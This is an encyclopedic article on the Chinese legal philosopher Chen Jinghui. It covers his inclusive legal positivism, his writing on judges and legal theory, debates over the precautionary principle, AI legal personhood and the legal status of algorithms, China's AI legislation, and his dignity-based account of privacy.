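# Chen Jinghui: Career and Writing on Law, Artificial Intelligence and Technology Risk

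## Career and main work in legal philosophy

Chen Jinghui (陈景辉) is a Chinese philosopher of law and a professor at Renmin University of China Law School in Beijing. He works in analytic jurisprudence, the part of legal philosophy concerned with what law is, how it differs from morality and what reasons it gives people to act. He published a book on legal positivism in 2007. He has since written about judges, rights, the constitution and the purpose of legal theory, and has drawn on this work in articles on technology risk, artificial intelligence, algorithms, privacy and codification.

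### Posts and publications

Before Renmin, Chen worked at China University of Political Science and Law, also in Beijing. The journal *法学研究* listed him at that university's Institute of Jurisprudence when it published his *原则、自由裁量与依法裁判* ("Principles, Discretion and Deciding According to Law") in 2006 and his *裁判可接受性概念之反省* ("Rethinking the Acceptability of Judgments") in 2009. The university's press published his book *法律的界限* ("The Limits of Law") in 2007. In September 2010 the Taiwanese legal philosopher Wang Peng-hsiang (2010) thanked him as a professor there in *反對安置命題* ("Against the Incorporation Thesis"), adding that the two had never met.

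Chen was a professor at Renmin by the first issue of 2022, according to the author note to his *隐私的价值独特性* ("The Distinctive Value of Privacy"). He therefore moved there in the eleven years before that, but none of these notes includes the year he moved or his degrees.

In other articles, Chen asked whether anyone can have a right to do wrong (2018) and whether there are rights that their holders cannot give up (2020). In a 2021 article, he asked whether a constitution is the general part of the legal system or the environment in which the system operates.

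### Legal positivism

Suppose a parliament follows its own procedure and passes a statute that bars members of one religion from owning land. The statute is plainly unjust, but is it law?

A legal positivist answers that it is, provided the country's officials treat such enactments as law. On this view, what the law is depends on social facts, such as votes, signatures and the habits of courts, and not necessarily on moral merit. A positivist can still condemn the statute and urge people to break it. Spaak and Mindus, in *Introduction*, present natural law thinkers as the positivists' main challengers. These thinkers hold that law is necessarily moral. The German jurist Gustav Radbruch made the narrower claim that an unjust statute loses its legal force only when its injustice becomes extreme. Wang (2009), in *法概念與分離命題* ("The Concept of Law and the Separation Thesis"), examines how the philosopher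 Robert Alexy used Radbruch's formula against positivism.

Chen's book deals with a later debate. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart had argued that a legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", a shared practice among officials that settles which norms count as law. In 1967 the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that judges in hard cases also rely on principles, such as the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that such principles bind judges because of their moral content, so no test based on a norm's origin can identify them.

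Positivists answered in two ways. Joseph Raz defended exclusive positivism, the view that only social sources identify law. On this view, a judge who applies a moral principle is applying a standard from outside the law, even if the judge has a legal duty to do so. Jules Coleman defended inclusive positivism, the view that a rule of recognition may contain a moral test and that principles passing it become law. If a constitution voids any statute that violates human dignity, Coleman would say that a court striking down the land statute is applying the law, while Raz would say that it is applying a moral standard from outside the law, as the law permits.

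Chen takes Coleman's side. Wang (2009), reviewing the book in *追尋當代英美法實證主義的發展軌跡* ("Tracing the Development of Contemporary Anglo-American Legal Positivism"), writes that it aims to show both that positivism, especially the inclusive kind, can distinguish law from morality and that law has its own authority. Chen arranged the argument by thesis instead of by author, beginning with the separation thesis, the claim that law and morality have no necessary connection.

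Wang thinks Chen left that thesis too loose. It could mean that people can identify the law without moral judgment, that tests of legal validity need not include moral ones, that moral principles need not become part of the law, or that legal argument need not involve moral argument. Chen seems to accept all but the last of these without explaining how they fit together. This matters for Chen's own position because an exclusive positivist says that identifying law never takes moral judgment, while an inclusive positivist can say only that it does not have to.

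The most serious objection to Chen's position comes from Dworkin's later work. Dworkin distinguished disputes about whether a legal test has been met from disputes about what the test is. Wang illustrates this with a smoking ban. Two lawyers may agree that the legislature completed the third reading of the bill and still disagree about whether this is enough to make smoking indoors illegal. If a convention among officials fixed the test, the officials would share it, and disputes about what the test is should not arise, but they do.

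Chen adopts Coleman's two replies. The first restates the convention more abstractly, so that judges agree on the rule and differ only over how to apply it. The second treats judging as a shared cooperative activity, which people can carry on while they argue about its terms. Wang doubts that either works. If the rule of recognition is stated abstractly enough, it becomes something like Chen's own formulation, that judges in hard cases should rely on the relevant moral principles. Almost any principle could enter the law through such a rule, and judges could not apply it without a moral argument. Wang writes that inclusive positivism then looks like Dworkin's theory under a thin layer of convention. Wang also regrets that Chen cited Dworkin's 2002 attack on Coleman but gave it too little weight.

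This objection seriously weakens Chen's formulation, but it does less damage to inclusive positivism in general. Many constitutions name particular moral standards, such as equality or a ban on cruel punishment, and a rule of recognition that refers to those standards has substantial content. The difficulty is greatest where no text names a standard and judges rely on morality anyway, the kind of case Dworkin had in mind. In his 2010 article, Wang went further and rejected the terms of the debate. Coleman and Alexy both treat law as a collection of norms and ask whether moral principles belong to it. Wang would rather ask what makes a statement about the law true.

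### Law and reasons for action

Even if the land statute is valid, it remains an open question whether anyone has a reason to obey it. Philosophers call this the problem of the normativity of law. Wang (2015), in *規則的規範性* ("The Normativity of Rules"), starts from Raz's account, on which something is normative if it is a reason, provides one or is connected to reasons in some other way. A land registrar who fears dismissal has a reason to enforce the statute, but a robber's threat gives its victim the same sort of reason. The harder problem is whether the fact that the statute is law gives anyone a further reason to follow it.

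Raz held that law necessarily has an authority which replaces the moral reasons people would otherwise weigh for themselves. He concluded that people must be able to identify law by its sources alone, because a rule does not replace those reasons if people have to weigh them again to identify it. Chen answers Raz with objections from several inclusive positivists. Wang considers the problem still open because, if moral principles can be law, an inclusive positivist must explain how law keeps an authority independent of morality.

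Scott Shapiro, another exclusive positivist, put the difficulty as a dilemma. A rule might require judges to decide hard cases by moral principle, and a judge might then apply a principle of fairness. If the judge applies the principle because it is morally sound, the rule makes no difference, since the judge would have applied the principle anyway. If the judge applies it because the rule requires it, the principle makes no difference, since anyone committed to the rule would already have reached that result. Shapiro thinks a legal norm must be able to change what people have reason to do, so the rule and the principle cannot both guide the judge as law.

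Chen follows Coleman here too, in holding that guiding conduct is not law's only function, so a norm can be law without changing anyone's reasoning. Chen concedes that this solution needs more testing, and he is right to, because the less a norm has to guide people, the harder it is to say what reason it gives them.

In *社会事实、价值与法律的规范性* ("Social Fact, Value and the Normativity of Law"), Shen Hongbin makes a related point against positivists in general. If law gives people reasons, a theory of law has to connect law to deeper values and show how it directs particular actions. To Shen, the disagreements Dworkin describes about the test for law suggest that norms fixed by social fact may become disconnected from those values in practice. Positivists can avoid this problem by keeping their account general, but then it offers little guidance on what to do. Shen adds that Shapiro himself has acknowledged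 that positivists underrated Dworkin's criticism and have yet to answer it.

Chen applied the idea of a reason to a more practical question in his 2009 article on public opinion and the courts. The public follows individual cases closely because a judgment both settles a dispute and sets a standard, and anyone might one day be a party to a similar case. When a verdict offends people's intuitions, public pressure can lead a court to change it. But Chen insists that this influence is not justified merely because it exists. He argues that public opinion does not easily become a justifying reason, the kind that could replace a legal standard as the basis for a judgment.

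Chen distinguishes "hard cases," in which the law is defective, from "disputed cases," in which the law is adequate but the public dislikes the result. Judges can use techniques such as analogy and interpretation to deal with defective law, but these are of no use in disputed cases. Some of his opponents argue on democratic grounds that courts belong to the people and should reflect their views. He replies that courts can be democratic directly or indirectly, and that the indirect form fits better with existing democratic institutions and with a judge's duties.

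This article can be reconciled with the book's inclusive positivism, which lets morality into the law, because a moral principle is different from a popular belief about morality. A judge could treat equality as a legal standard and still refuse to count letters to the court.

### The rule of law and the judge

The rule of law is the ideal that power is exercised under general, public and stable rules. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave its best-known formulation, a list of eight principles. Laws should be general, public, clear, consistent and reasonably stable. They should rarely apply to past conduct and should not be too hard to obey, and officials should act in line with them. A government could draft the land statute to satisfy most or all of these principles, which is why philosophers dispute whether the ideal also needs moral content.

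In *为何法治概念应包含“基本正义要求”* ("Why the Concept of the Rule of Law Should Include a Requirement of Basic Justice"), Zhang Tu (2025) argues that Fuller's principles cannot distinguish the rule of law from mere rule by means of law, because almost any society that governs through law needs them to some extent. Zhang adds a requirement of basic justice, with fundamental human rights and freedoms at its core. Zhang intends this as a minimum that any richer theory of a just legal order would have to meet first.

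In a 2012 article, *法律的内在价值与法治* ("The Intrinsic Value of Law and the Rule of Law"), Chen approached the rule of law through the idea of intrinsic value. He later cited the article for the notion of constitutive value, which he contrasts with the value of a tool. A tool can be replaced by a better one, but a thing stops being what it is if it loses a constitutive part. The contrast matters for the rule of law because a government that values legality only as a tool has no reason to keep it once it finds a more efficient one.

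In a 2006 article, Chen examines what deciding according to law requires of judges. He observes that foreign theorists had concentrated on how rules differ from principles, while Chinese practice raised the problem of what a judge should do when a rule and a principle conflict. Principles leave judges a great deal of discretion, so a judge who sets aside a clear rule in the name of a principle may end up deciding as he or she pleases.

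Scholars had proposed two main safeguards for judges' departures from legal rules. One required judges to exhaust the available rules before turning to principles, and the other relied on discretion in the individual case. Chen finds serious theoretical difficulties in both. He would instead let judges depart from a rule only if the decision is universal, satisfies the principle of proportionality, and respects the systematic character of the legal order. Judges must therefore be able to defend the departure as more than a response to one case.

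Chen's conditions limit when a judge may depart from a rule, but they do not settle the dispute with Zhang over whether a state whose judges faithfully applied the land statute would have the rule of law.

### Why legal theory matters

In 2014 Chen published an article in the journal *法学* (no. 3) on why legal theory matters and where jurisprudence belongs within legal scholarship. Many Chinese legal scholars had reason to ask these questions. According to Lei Lei's *法理论* ("Legal Theory"), branches of law such as civil and criminal law had developed their own technical doctrine over some twenty years, until specialists in one could hardly follow the debates in another. Pan Weijiang's *在科学性与实践性之间* ("Between Science and Practice", 2019) lists the criticisms of jurisprudence: it is not scientific enough, it has little practical use, and the branches of law make it redundant.

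In his 2014 article, Chen distinguishes legislative questions (立法论), about what law should be made, from interpretive questions (解释论), about how to read and apply existing law. He relies on this distinction again in his later work. Specialists often use it to argue that once the legislature has passed a statute, scholars should stop debating why it was needed and start interpreting it. Pei Honghui (2022), in *规范性立法法理学* ("Normative Legislative Jurisprudence"), describes a similar shift across modern legal theory, from asking which law is right to asking how to understand law correctly, and argues that it pushed legislation to the margins of the discipline.

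Chen accepts the distinction but denies that it ends the discussion. Chen's example is China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. When the wording of a provision allows several readings, a court's choice among them may depend on whether the statute belongs to public or private law. Which of the two it belongs to is still a question about existing law, but answering it requires asking why personal information deserves protection, which is a legislative question. Chen calls this climb from practical to theoretical questions a "gradient of justification" (辩护梯度).

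This gives legal theory a role that the branches of law cannot easily fill. Lei argues differently but reaches a compatible conclusion, that legal theory organises the branches' concepts, criticises their doctrines and assesses their claims to knowledge.

A sceptic could object that appealing to a statute's purpose lets judges rewrite it according to their own view of what the legislature should have wanted. This appeal to purpose also brings Chen close to Dworkin, for whom the right reading of the law depends on its best moral justification. Chen can partly answer the sceptic, because both levels of interpretation take the enacted text as given, and the statute's purpose matters only when that text supports more than one reading. How much this restrains judges depends on how often statutes are ambiguous. A new statute on a new technology, with few precedents, is likely to be ambiguous often.

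## Technology risk, algorithms and whether AI can be a legal subject

Chen has written three articles on how the law should respond to new technology. In 2018 he published *捍卫预防原则：科技风险的法律姿态* ("Defending the Precautionary Principle: The Law's Stance on Technology Risk") and *人工智能的法律挑战：应该从哪里开始？* ("The Legal Challenge of Artificial Intelligence: Where Should We Begin?"), followed in 2020 by *算法的法律性质：言论、商业秘密还是正当程序？* ("The Legal Nature of Algorithms: Speech, Trade Secrets or Due Process?"). The first title includes his conclusion, that the precautionary principle deserves defending, but the other two are questions and don't indicate his answers. The detailed arguments that follow are from other scholars, and Chen may not share them.

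### The precautionary principle

Suppose a company wants to run driverless buses in a city, and engineers cannot yet predict how the software will behave in heavy snow. Ordinarily the city would need clear evidence of danger before it could restrict the company. Under the precautionary principle, serious possible harm can justify protective measures before scientists have established whether the harm will occur.

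Su Yu (2021), in *风险预防原则的结构化阐释* ("A Structured Account of the Precautionary Principle"), traces the precautionary principle to German rules on air pollution. The United Nations adopted a strict version in its 1982 World Charter for Nature. Anyone proposing an activity that might irreparably damage nature had to show that the benefits would exceed the damage, and the activity could not go ahead until its possible effects were fully understood. Governments later extended the principle well beyond the environment.

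Anyone who defends the precautionary principle is therefore choosing among several versions of it. Su uses four listed by the American scholar Richard Stewart. The mildest allows the city to regulate the buses even though nobody has proved them dangerous. A stricter version requires a margin of safety, such as a speed limit well below the speed at which tests begin to show harm. Another requires the company to install the best available safety technology unless it can show that the buses pose no appreciable risk. The strictest keeps the buses off the road until the company has shown that they pose no appreciable risk.

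Cass Sunstein, another American legal scholar, objects to the strict versions because hardly any company can prove its product harmless. He argues that a rule demanding such proof amounts to a ban, and the public loses any benefits the product would have brought. Noah Sachs replies that the burden of proof gives companies a reason to study the dangers of their products before selling them. Without it, the firm that knows most about the bus software has little incentive to look for its faults.

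Su tries to get past this dispute by asking what kind of uncertainty the regulator faces. If experts can estimate the probability of harm, the regulator should keep its measures in proportion to the expected damage. If they cannot, Su recommends a version of the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For each measure, the regulator adds the burden it imposes to the harm that could still occur, then picks the measure with the lowest total. The invented figures below show how much the two methods can differ.

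| Option | Burden of the measure | Worst remaining harm | Worst-case total | Expected total if the worst harm has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the buses | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Require a safety driver | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3.04 |
| Allow them freely | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |

Under the minimax rule, the city would require a safety driver. But if it knew the chance of the worst crash was 1%, free operation would have the lowest expected cost.

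Sunstein thinks minimax may suit only fields such as national security, because it tends to exaggerate danger and a regulator can sometimes do better by gathering information than by acting at once. Su answers that a city can do both, tightening the rules now and loosening them as it learns more. Su also argues that one person's profit does not justify another's irreversible injury. This is a good reason to protect pedestrians who gain nothing from the buses, but it is weaker when the same people face danger either way, since human bus drivers also have accidents.

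Su's method can take account of this, because Su counts lost benefits as part of a measure's burden. In a region short of electricity, for example, the burden of banning a nuclear power station includes the harm caused by the shortage. This partly meets Sunstein's objection. But the regulator must then imagine the worst consequences of a ban as well as those of the technology, and the result may depend on which disasters officials happen to think of.

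The rules of proof also favour caution. People who oppose an activity need only show that the danger is scientifically plausible, while its operator must remove almost all reasonable doubt. Su accepts that many companies will fail this test, because the principle exists to stop people from profiting from activities that seriously harm others. But Su would let a company return at any time with evidence for lighter rules.

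One of Su's Chinese cases shows how this can work without much official discretion. Li Guangming processed tenderloin without a licence on premises of less than 100 square metres. Li claimed the status of a small workshop, which is open only to makers of traditional, low-risk foods. A court in Zhejiang province held that Li had broken the law because a published national scoring table rated meat processing as medium or high risk. The ruling did not depend on proof that Li's meat had made anyone ill.

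A published table fits the rule of law fairly well, since Li could have consulted it beforehand, but China has been adding open-ended preventive powers, which fit it less well. Huang Wenyi (2024), a colleague of Chen's at Renmin, examines the trend in *论预防型法治* ("On the Preventive Rule of Law"). By Huang's preliminary count, more than 120 of the 300 laws then in force had chapters or articles that expressly mention prevention. A 2023 draft revision of the public security law included penalties for releasing lit sky lanterns, a festival custom in some places, because they can start fires.

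Huang largely welcomes this development. Courts can order compensation after a death or the destruction of a relic, but they cannot undo the loss. Huang also warns that officials can misuse prevention or take it too far, and wants limits on preventive powers and regular review of how they work. Any defence of the precautionary principle must answer this worry, because a power to stop whatever might cause harm can apply to almost anything, unlike a rule against causing harm, which tells people fairly clearly what to avoid.

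### Where to begin with AI

Much Chinese writing on AI and law begins by asking whether a machine could be a legal subject, an entity that can hold legal rights and duties. *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("An Analysis of the Legal Personality of Intelligent Robots", 2018) calls this the issue to resolve first. Law has traditionally governed relations among people. If robots had legal personality, law would also have to govern relations between people and robots, and among robots.

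Liu Yanhong (2019) criticizes much of this literature in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in Legal Research on AI"). Liu describes a sharp rise in articles on AI in criminal law from 2017, possibly encouraged by the government's AI development plan. Liu argues that many of them simply attach "AI" to a legal topic, or mistake an ordinary problem of applying the law for a fundamental question about AI.

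If a driverless bus injures a pedestrian, a court can start by asking familiar questions, such as whether the software was defective or the operator ignored a warning. Liu's criticism is convincing when the answers identify someone who can fairly be held responsible. It is weaker when a system has learned behaviour that nobody programmed or could have foreseen. Lawyers then have to decide whether to extend the liability of the people who make and operate the machine or look for another solution. Some have proposed making the machine itself liable.

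### Could an AI system be a legal subject?

In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested "electronic personality" for autonomous robots, and that October Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia. Feng Jie (2019) argues against such steps in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("A Jurisprudential Reflection on the Legal Status of AI Agents").

For Feng, a legal subject must first have the capacity of will, meaning that it can recognise its rights and duties and choose or adjust its conduct in response. The law must also have good reason to grant it standing. Slaves had the capacity of will, but the law of slave societies refused them standing.

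Companies look like a counterexample because they have no minds of their own. Feng answers that a company consists of people, and that the law treats what its officers do under its charter as the company's own acts. When a company signs a lease, a human being decides to sign. A robot does not consist of people, and no officer makes its decisions. Treating a company as a legal subject also benefits people, because it keeps the company's property separate from its investors' and limits what the investors can lose.

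Feng therefore thinks robots are more like chimpanzees. A chimpanzee that is hit for taking another's banana may stop doing it, but it has learned only that taking bananas leads to pain, not that it *ought* not to take them. In Feng's view, AI that learns its own rules from data can likewise find regularities and change its behaviour, but it has no grasp of obligation. Feng also cites a New York court that in 2015 refused to recognise two chimpanzees as legal persons, partly because they cannot bear legal duties.

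This comparison is partly out of date, because Feng wrote before chatbots could explain in ordinary language why someone ought to keep a promise. Chimpanzees do nothing like this, but such an explanation does not prove that the system understands obligation, and a court would need some other way to tell whether it does.

Babies are a greater difficulty for Feng's test, because a newborn can inherit a house without understanding ownership. Feng could reply that a guardian acts for the child, and does note that the law attributes a representative's acts to a person who lacks capacity. But a legislature could then give a robot a guardian too. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* ("The Status of AI as a Legal Subject by Fiction, Revisited", 2024) includes a similar proposal, in which AI would become a legal subject by fiction, with a human-made system of supervisors, property and liability around it. Feng's stronger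 argument is that people don't need such a fiction.

That argument is about who compensates the pedestrian. The bus's owner, manufacturer or user could pay directly, contribute to a compensation fund or buy compulsory insurance, and none of these arrangements requires the bus to be a legal subject. Personhood might even help people avoid paying. Feng imagines a pet owner who sets aside some money as the pet's "own property" and tells the victim of a bite that there is nothing more to claim. A bus company could likewise set aside some money for each bus and refuse to pay more.

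*"电子人"法律主体论* ("The 'Electronic Person' as a Legal Subject", 2018) makes the opposing case. It argues that existing AI is already too autonomous to be treated like traditional machinery, and that future human-level AI would not be a mere object. Part of the argument is economic. A care robot might notice that supplies are low and order good-quality replacements that the patient thinks are too expensive. If the robot is only an object, the patient bears the whole consequence of the purchase, so patients will trust such robots less and spend more time checking them. If the robot is an electronic person, the law can treat it as the patient's agent and apply the ordinary rules of agency, which would lower the cost of the transaction.

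The problem in the example is real, but the proposed solution mostly shifts the cost to the shop, which bears the loss if the robot exceeded its authority and the patient does not have to pay. The shop will then want to check what each robot may buy. Personhood makes a difference only if the robot has its own money, which somebody has to provide. A spending limit or a right to return goods would protect the patient with much simpler legal rules.

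The same article makes a moral argument that when a driverless car must choose whom to protect in a crash, responsibility should generally rest with the electronic person, because programmers could face endless responsibility if every such choice counted as their own. But that is a reason to limit programmers' responsibility, and it does not show that the car can be responsible in their place. Relieving programmers of all responsibility would also weaken their incentive to design the car carefully.

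Shi Guanbin (2019) takes a middle position in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On the Civil Subject Status of AI"). Shi sees no objection in principle to giving AI this status. A legislature could require insurance money for each AI system, much as companies have registered capital, so that the system could pay damages. But Shi thinks there is no hurry, because existing law can still handle the problems AI raises, and that the decision should depend on whether the new status would serve human interests better. Shi's practical conclusion is close to Feng's, but Shi does not share Feng's claim that machines are the wrong kind of thing to have legal status.

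Criminal lawyers have since tried a narrower approach. Wu Yisen (2025), a postdoctoral researcher at Renmin, argues in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径* ("An Acting-Subject Approach to Liability for AI Crimes") that AI could count as the one who acts in a crime without bearing criminal responsibility. Courts could then use the existing rules on crimes with several participants, such as those for a supervisor who fails to prevent another's act. Feng insists that an entity either is a legal subject or is not. Wu's proposal can be consistent with this view because an acting subject in Wu's sense need not have rights or duties.

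Chen's positivism does not show which side he would take, because a positivist can accept a statute as valid law and still think it is a mistake.

### Speech, trade secrets or due process

Suppose the bus company's software also decides which districts get a service, and residents of a district without one want to know why. Their chances of finding out depend partly on how the law classifies the algorithm, which is the question in the title of Chen's 2020 article. If its output is speech, the company can resist regulation as an attack on free expression. If the algorithm is a trade secret, the company can refuse to reveal it. If due process (the right to a fair procedure) applies, the residents can ask for reasons and a chance to challenge the decision. They might first have to show that the company is acting on the city's behalf, since due process traditionally binds public authorities.

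According to Zuo Yilu's *算法与言论* ("Algorithms and Speech"), American companies have had considerable success in court arguing that the results an algorithm displays are speech, comparable to what a person chooses to say. Scholars have mostly debated whether an algorithm is a speaker and whether its output is speech. Zuo thinks opponents of protection have the better case on the first question, while supporters can rely on precedents about newspapers and video games to argue that the output is speech.

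Zuo also discusses a more practical approach, which contrasts the interests of speakers with those of their audience. If free speech protects listeners, a court might protect what an AI system produces without deciding that the system has rights. But the residents could argue that they are the audience, and that knowing how the company reached its decision would serve them better.

In *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The Myth of Algorithmic Transparency"), Shen Weiwei argues that transparency is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and should play only a supporting role. Shen prefers to hold people accountable afterward for what algorithms do. The residents may care less about seeing the source code than about getting a bus. A court could also keep the code secret while requiring the company to justify its decision, so treating an algorithm as a trade secret need not rule out due process.

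Shen's preference for acting afterwards is in some tension with the precautionary principle, though both can have a place. The case for acting in advance is much stronger for the software that controls the brakes than for the software that plans the routes, because the city can restore a bus service to a district that lost it unfairly but cannot undo a pedestrian's death.

### China's AI legislation in 2026

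As of June 2026, China had no single AI law. Regulators instead issued many targeted rules for particular technologies, uses and risks, and relied on existing cybersecurity, data and information laws for the rest. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Legal Landscapes*, call this "small-incision" legislation.

Legal scholars had already been preparing a broader statute. Zhang and Yang worked with other experts on a draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, that sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for the misuse of AI. In most cases it would allow models to be trained on copyrighted material, and it would protect intellectual property in works that people create with AI's help. Both drafters joined the 2024 forum *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"), by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues. The forum's editors reported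 that most scholars now wanted faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and particular rules.

Mei Xiaying (2025) argued in *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("Fundamental Issues of AI Legislation") that the time for a unified AI law had not fully come. Mei held that such a law needs its own new and coherent subject matter, and proposed basing it on deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between humans and machines. A month later Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser, wrote in the official *Legal Daily* that work on AI legislation should advance. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reported that the call had revived the debate.

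By June 2026 China had committed to more research on AI legislation and to moving ahead with drafting, according to *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* ("China's AI Legislation: From Preventing Risk to Seeking Fit"), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *二十一世紀* (*Twenty-First Century*). The essay warns against drafting the law around a list of risks. People who fear everything from biased algorithms to a loss of human control tend to want strict rules for all AI at once, although systems differ in what they can do and where people use them. The essay instead proposes matching a system's capability and intelligence to the task. A supporter of the precautionary principle could accept much of this. Su's version also requires a separate judgment about each activity, and a regulator would learn little about how to treat a chatbot from the rules for a driverless bus.

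## Privacy and the place of digital law in the legal system

China's legislature adopted the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021. A few months later, in his article on the distinctive value of privacy, Chen argued that personal information deserves legal protection because of privacy, which has a value that nothing else can replace.

### Why the question survived the statute

Chen thinks it matters that this statute's name leaves its purpose unclear, because interpreting a statute can lead back to its purpose. Saying that the law protects personal information because personal information is important would be circular. Some further value has to explain why it is important, and the choice of value affects how lawyers classify the law. China's Civil Code already includes a right to privacy. If the new law also exists to protect privacy, it looks more like private law, which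 governs relations between individuals. If it protects personal information as such, it looks more like public law, centred on the state's duty of protection. A patient whose clinic leaked her records might rely mainly on her own claim against the clinic under the private-law reading, and on a regulator under the public-law reading.

Some scholars defend the law's name by pointing out that personal information involves three values: privacy, the right to know and freedom of speech. Chen replies that the last two explain when other people may obtain information, so only privacy is a reason to protect it.

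Chen takes a second defence of the name more seriously. Reductionists about privacy believe that other values already cover whatever matters about privacy. If they are right, "privacy" and "personal information" are both labels for something more basic, and there is little reason to prefer one to the other. He therefore has to refute reductionism before he can read the statute as a privacy law.

### The case for reductionism

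The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson set out the reductionist argument in 1975. Chen divides it into two steps.

The first is that learning something about people without their permission does not always violate their privacy. If a couple quarrel with the windows open, a passer-by who hears them does nothing wrong. If they close the windows and he creeps up to listen, he violates their privacy. He may learn exactly the same thing in both cases, so the wrong must lie in how he learns it.

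In the second step, Thomson argues that some ways of learning things are wrong because they violate people's rights over their property or their own person. For example, the owner of a picture is entitled to hide it, so anyone who secretly looks at it violates a property right. On this view, the right to privacy is a cluster of these other rights.

Thomson's critics usually attack the second step. Some say that privacy gives people control over information about themselves. Others say that it lets people form relationships, because they tell friends things they would not tell strangers. Chen finds both replies inadequate. He argues that control is just autonomy, which also covers the choice between noodles and rice, and that if privacy is only a means of forming relationships, people could replace it with a better one.

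He also thinks these critics concede too much by accepting the first step. If a man hacks into your computer and sees an intimate photograph of you, the hacking and the seeing are separate acts, since he could have hacked in to steal bank details or seen the photograph by breaking into your house. If seeing it without permission is not wrong in itself, the only wrong is the hacking, which violates your property. To show that privacy has its own value, Chen must show that knowing can itself be a violation.

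Before doing so, he strengthens Thomson's case. If knowing were enough to violate privacy, a violent husband could use privacy to hide what he does at home. Excluding bad conduct from privacy would not solve this, because investigators usually have to look through everything to find it. And a fact stays the same when somebody discovers it, so it is hard to see how the discovery does harm.

Chen first answers that concealment is not always dishonest. A married man who goes to a matchmaking event without mentioning his wife deceives people, but two traders who hide their best prices do not, because each knows the other is bargaining. A duty to be completely open would also expose people with unpopular views to social pressure. Chen compares a society with such a duty to a prison in which everyone is both inmate and guard. These points show that people may keep some things to themselves, but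 not yet that someone who discovers those things wrongs them.

### "I am me" and "I am human"

The main argument starts from how knowledge changes the way people see one another. They see a stranger simply as a person, but as they learn about her history, habits and faults, they come to see her as a particular individual. Treating her as "I am me" (我是我) means treating her as that individual deserves, while treating her as "I am human" (我是人) means giving her what every person deserves, whatever she has done.

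Chen connects this contrast with the American philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between appraisal respect, which depends on a person's merits, and recognition respect, which depends only on being a person. People can forfeit appraisal respect by behaving badly, and others may then justifiably think less of them, but nobody can forfeit recognition respect.

A judge can despise what a defendant did and still respect the defendant as a human being. These attitudes can coexist in theory, but Chen thinks they compete in practice. Nobody is morally perfect, so the more people know about someone, the more reasons they have to think badly of her. Chen believes this disrespect gradually weakens the respect she deserves as a person, and that complete knowledge would destroy it. Privacy prevents this by entitling her to demand that others treat her as a human being, even though she is also a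 particular individual. Without it, they would treat her only as that individual ("I am me"), and her dignity would suffer.

This protection excludes several kinds of information, including a person's name, crimes and other matters of public welfare, and whatever observers work out from things a person has chosen to show them, as long as the observers do not spread it. Noticing that a man is wearing a wig therefore does not violate his privacy. Excluding crimes only partly solves the problem of an investigator who must read everything to find one. Chen could say that the search violates privacy but that the public interest sometimes justifies it.

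### Testing the argument

In an example that is not Chen's, a manager secretly opens an employee's medical file and reads that she once had treatment for depression. He puts the file back, tells nobody and treats her exactly as before, and she never finds out.

Most people would probably say that he has wronged her, and Chen can explain why. The manager now knows her as someone with a particular history, which she had not chosen to show him.

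A reductionist can reply that the wrong was opening the file. The employee may not own the paper, but whoever keeps the file owes her a duty to keep it confidential, and the manager interfered with that duty. One test of this reply is a case where a hospital emails the manager the file by mistake, and he reads the diagnosis before he realises what it is. He learns just as much as in the original case, yet he does not seem to have wronged her.

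This is a strong objection to the claim that knowing is enough to violate privacy, but it leaves out the innocent manager's duties. He should still stop reading, keep the diagnosis to himself and try not to let it affect how he sees her. The reductionist might compare him to someone who must return a lost wallet, but he cannot give the knowledge back. His continuing duty is easier to explain for Chen, who thinks privacy requires others to restrain both their curiosity and their disrespect.

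The example also shows that Chen's claim that complete knowledge destroys recognition respect is too strong. Depression is not a moral fault, and the manager thinks no less of the employee. Doctors and close friends often know a great deal about people without respecting them less as human beings. Chen could say instead that privacy reduces the risk of disrespect, but that would make privacy a tool for protecting dignity, and a strict ban on discrimination might serve the same purpose. He raised this same objection against the theory based on relationships.

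Chen gives a better answer in his reply to critics who say that his own theory reduces privacy to dignity and autonomy. He places privacy between the two, as each person's power to decide whether to insist on being treated as "I am human". The manager took that decision away from the employee, whatever he thinks of her. The decision is much more specific than a choice between noodles and rice, although a reductionist will still call it autonomy under another name. This specificity is enough to give privacy a distinctive role, but not to support Chen's further claim that civilisation would be impossible without privacy.

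### Zhu Zhen's defence of a rights model

In his article, Chen explains why the law should protect personal information but says less about the form that protection should take. Zhu Zhen, a legal theorist at Jilin University, takes up that question in *捍卫权利模式* ("Defending the Rights Model"), published in the same issue of *环球法律评论* (*Global Law Review*). Zhu (2022) notes that neither the Civil Code nor the 2021 statute uses the term "right to personal information". The Civil Code provides that the law protects such information, and the statute refers more loosely to "rights and interests" in it.

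Many scholars approve of this caution. Many people can use the same data at once, and commerce and ordinary social life depend on its circulation. Gao Fuping, whom Zhu discusses at length, concludes that society, rather than each individual, should control how people use personal information.

Zhu thinks this wrongly sets rights against the public interest. The public has an interest in privacy as well as in the free flow of information and the economic use of data, and each of these interests can support a right. Medical research may justify limiting a patient's control over her genetic data, but that would not mean she has no right to it.

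Zhu takes the positive argument from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who imagined a world much like ours but without rights. Its inhabitants could not claim anything as their due, and Feinberg thought that making claims is the basis of self-respect. If the employee has a right, she can complain to the manager as the person he wronged, whereas she may have to wait for officials to act if the law only tells the state to protect her information. A right can also support new duties as technology changes. European Union law, for example, includes specific rights to see, correct and erase personal data under a more general right.

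Chen and Zhu both appeal to dignity, but Chen thinks it depends partly on what others do not know about a person, while Zhu thinks it depends on being able to make a claim. Chen's account is therefore more useful before the employee learns of the manager's snooping, and Zhu's is more useful afterward.

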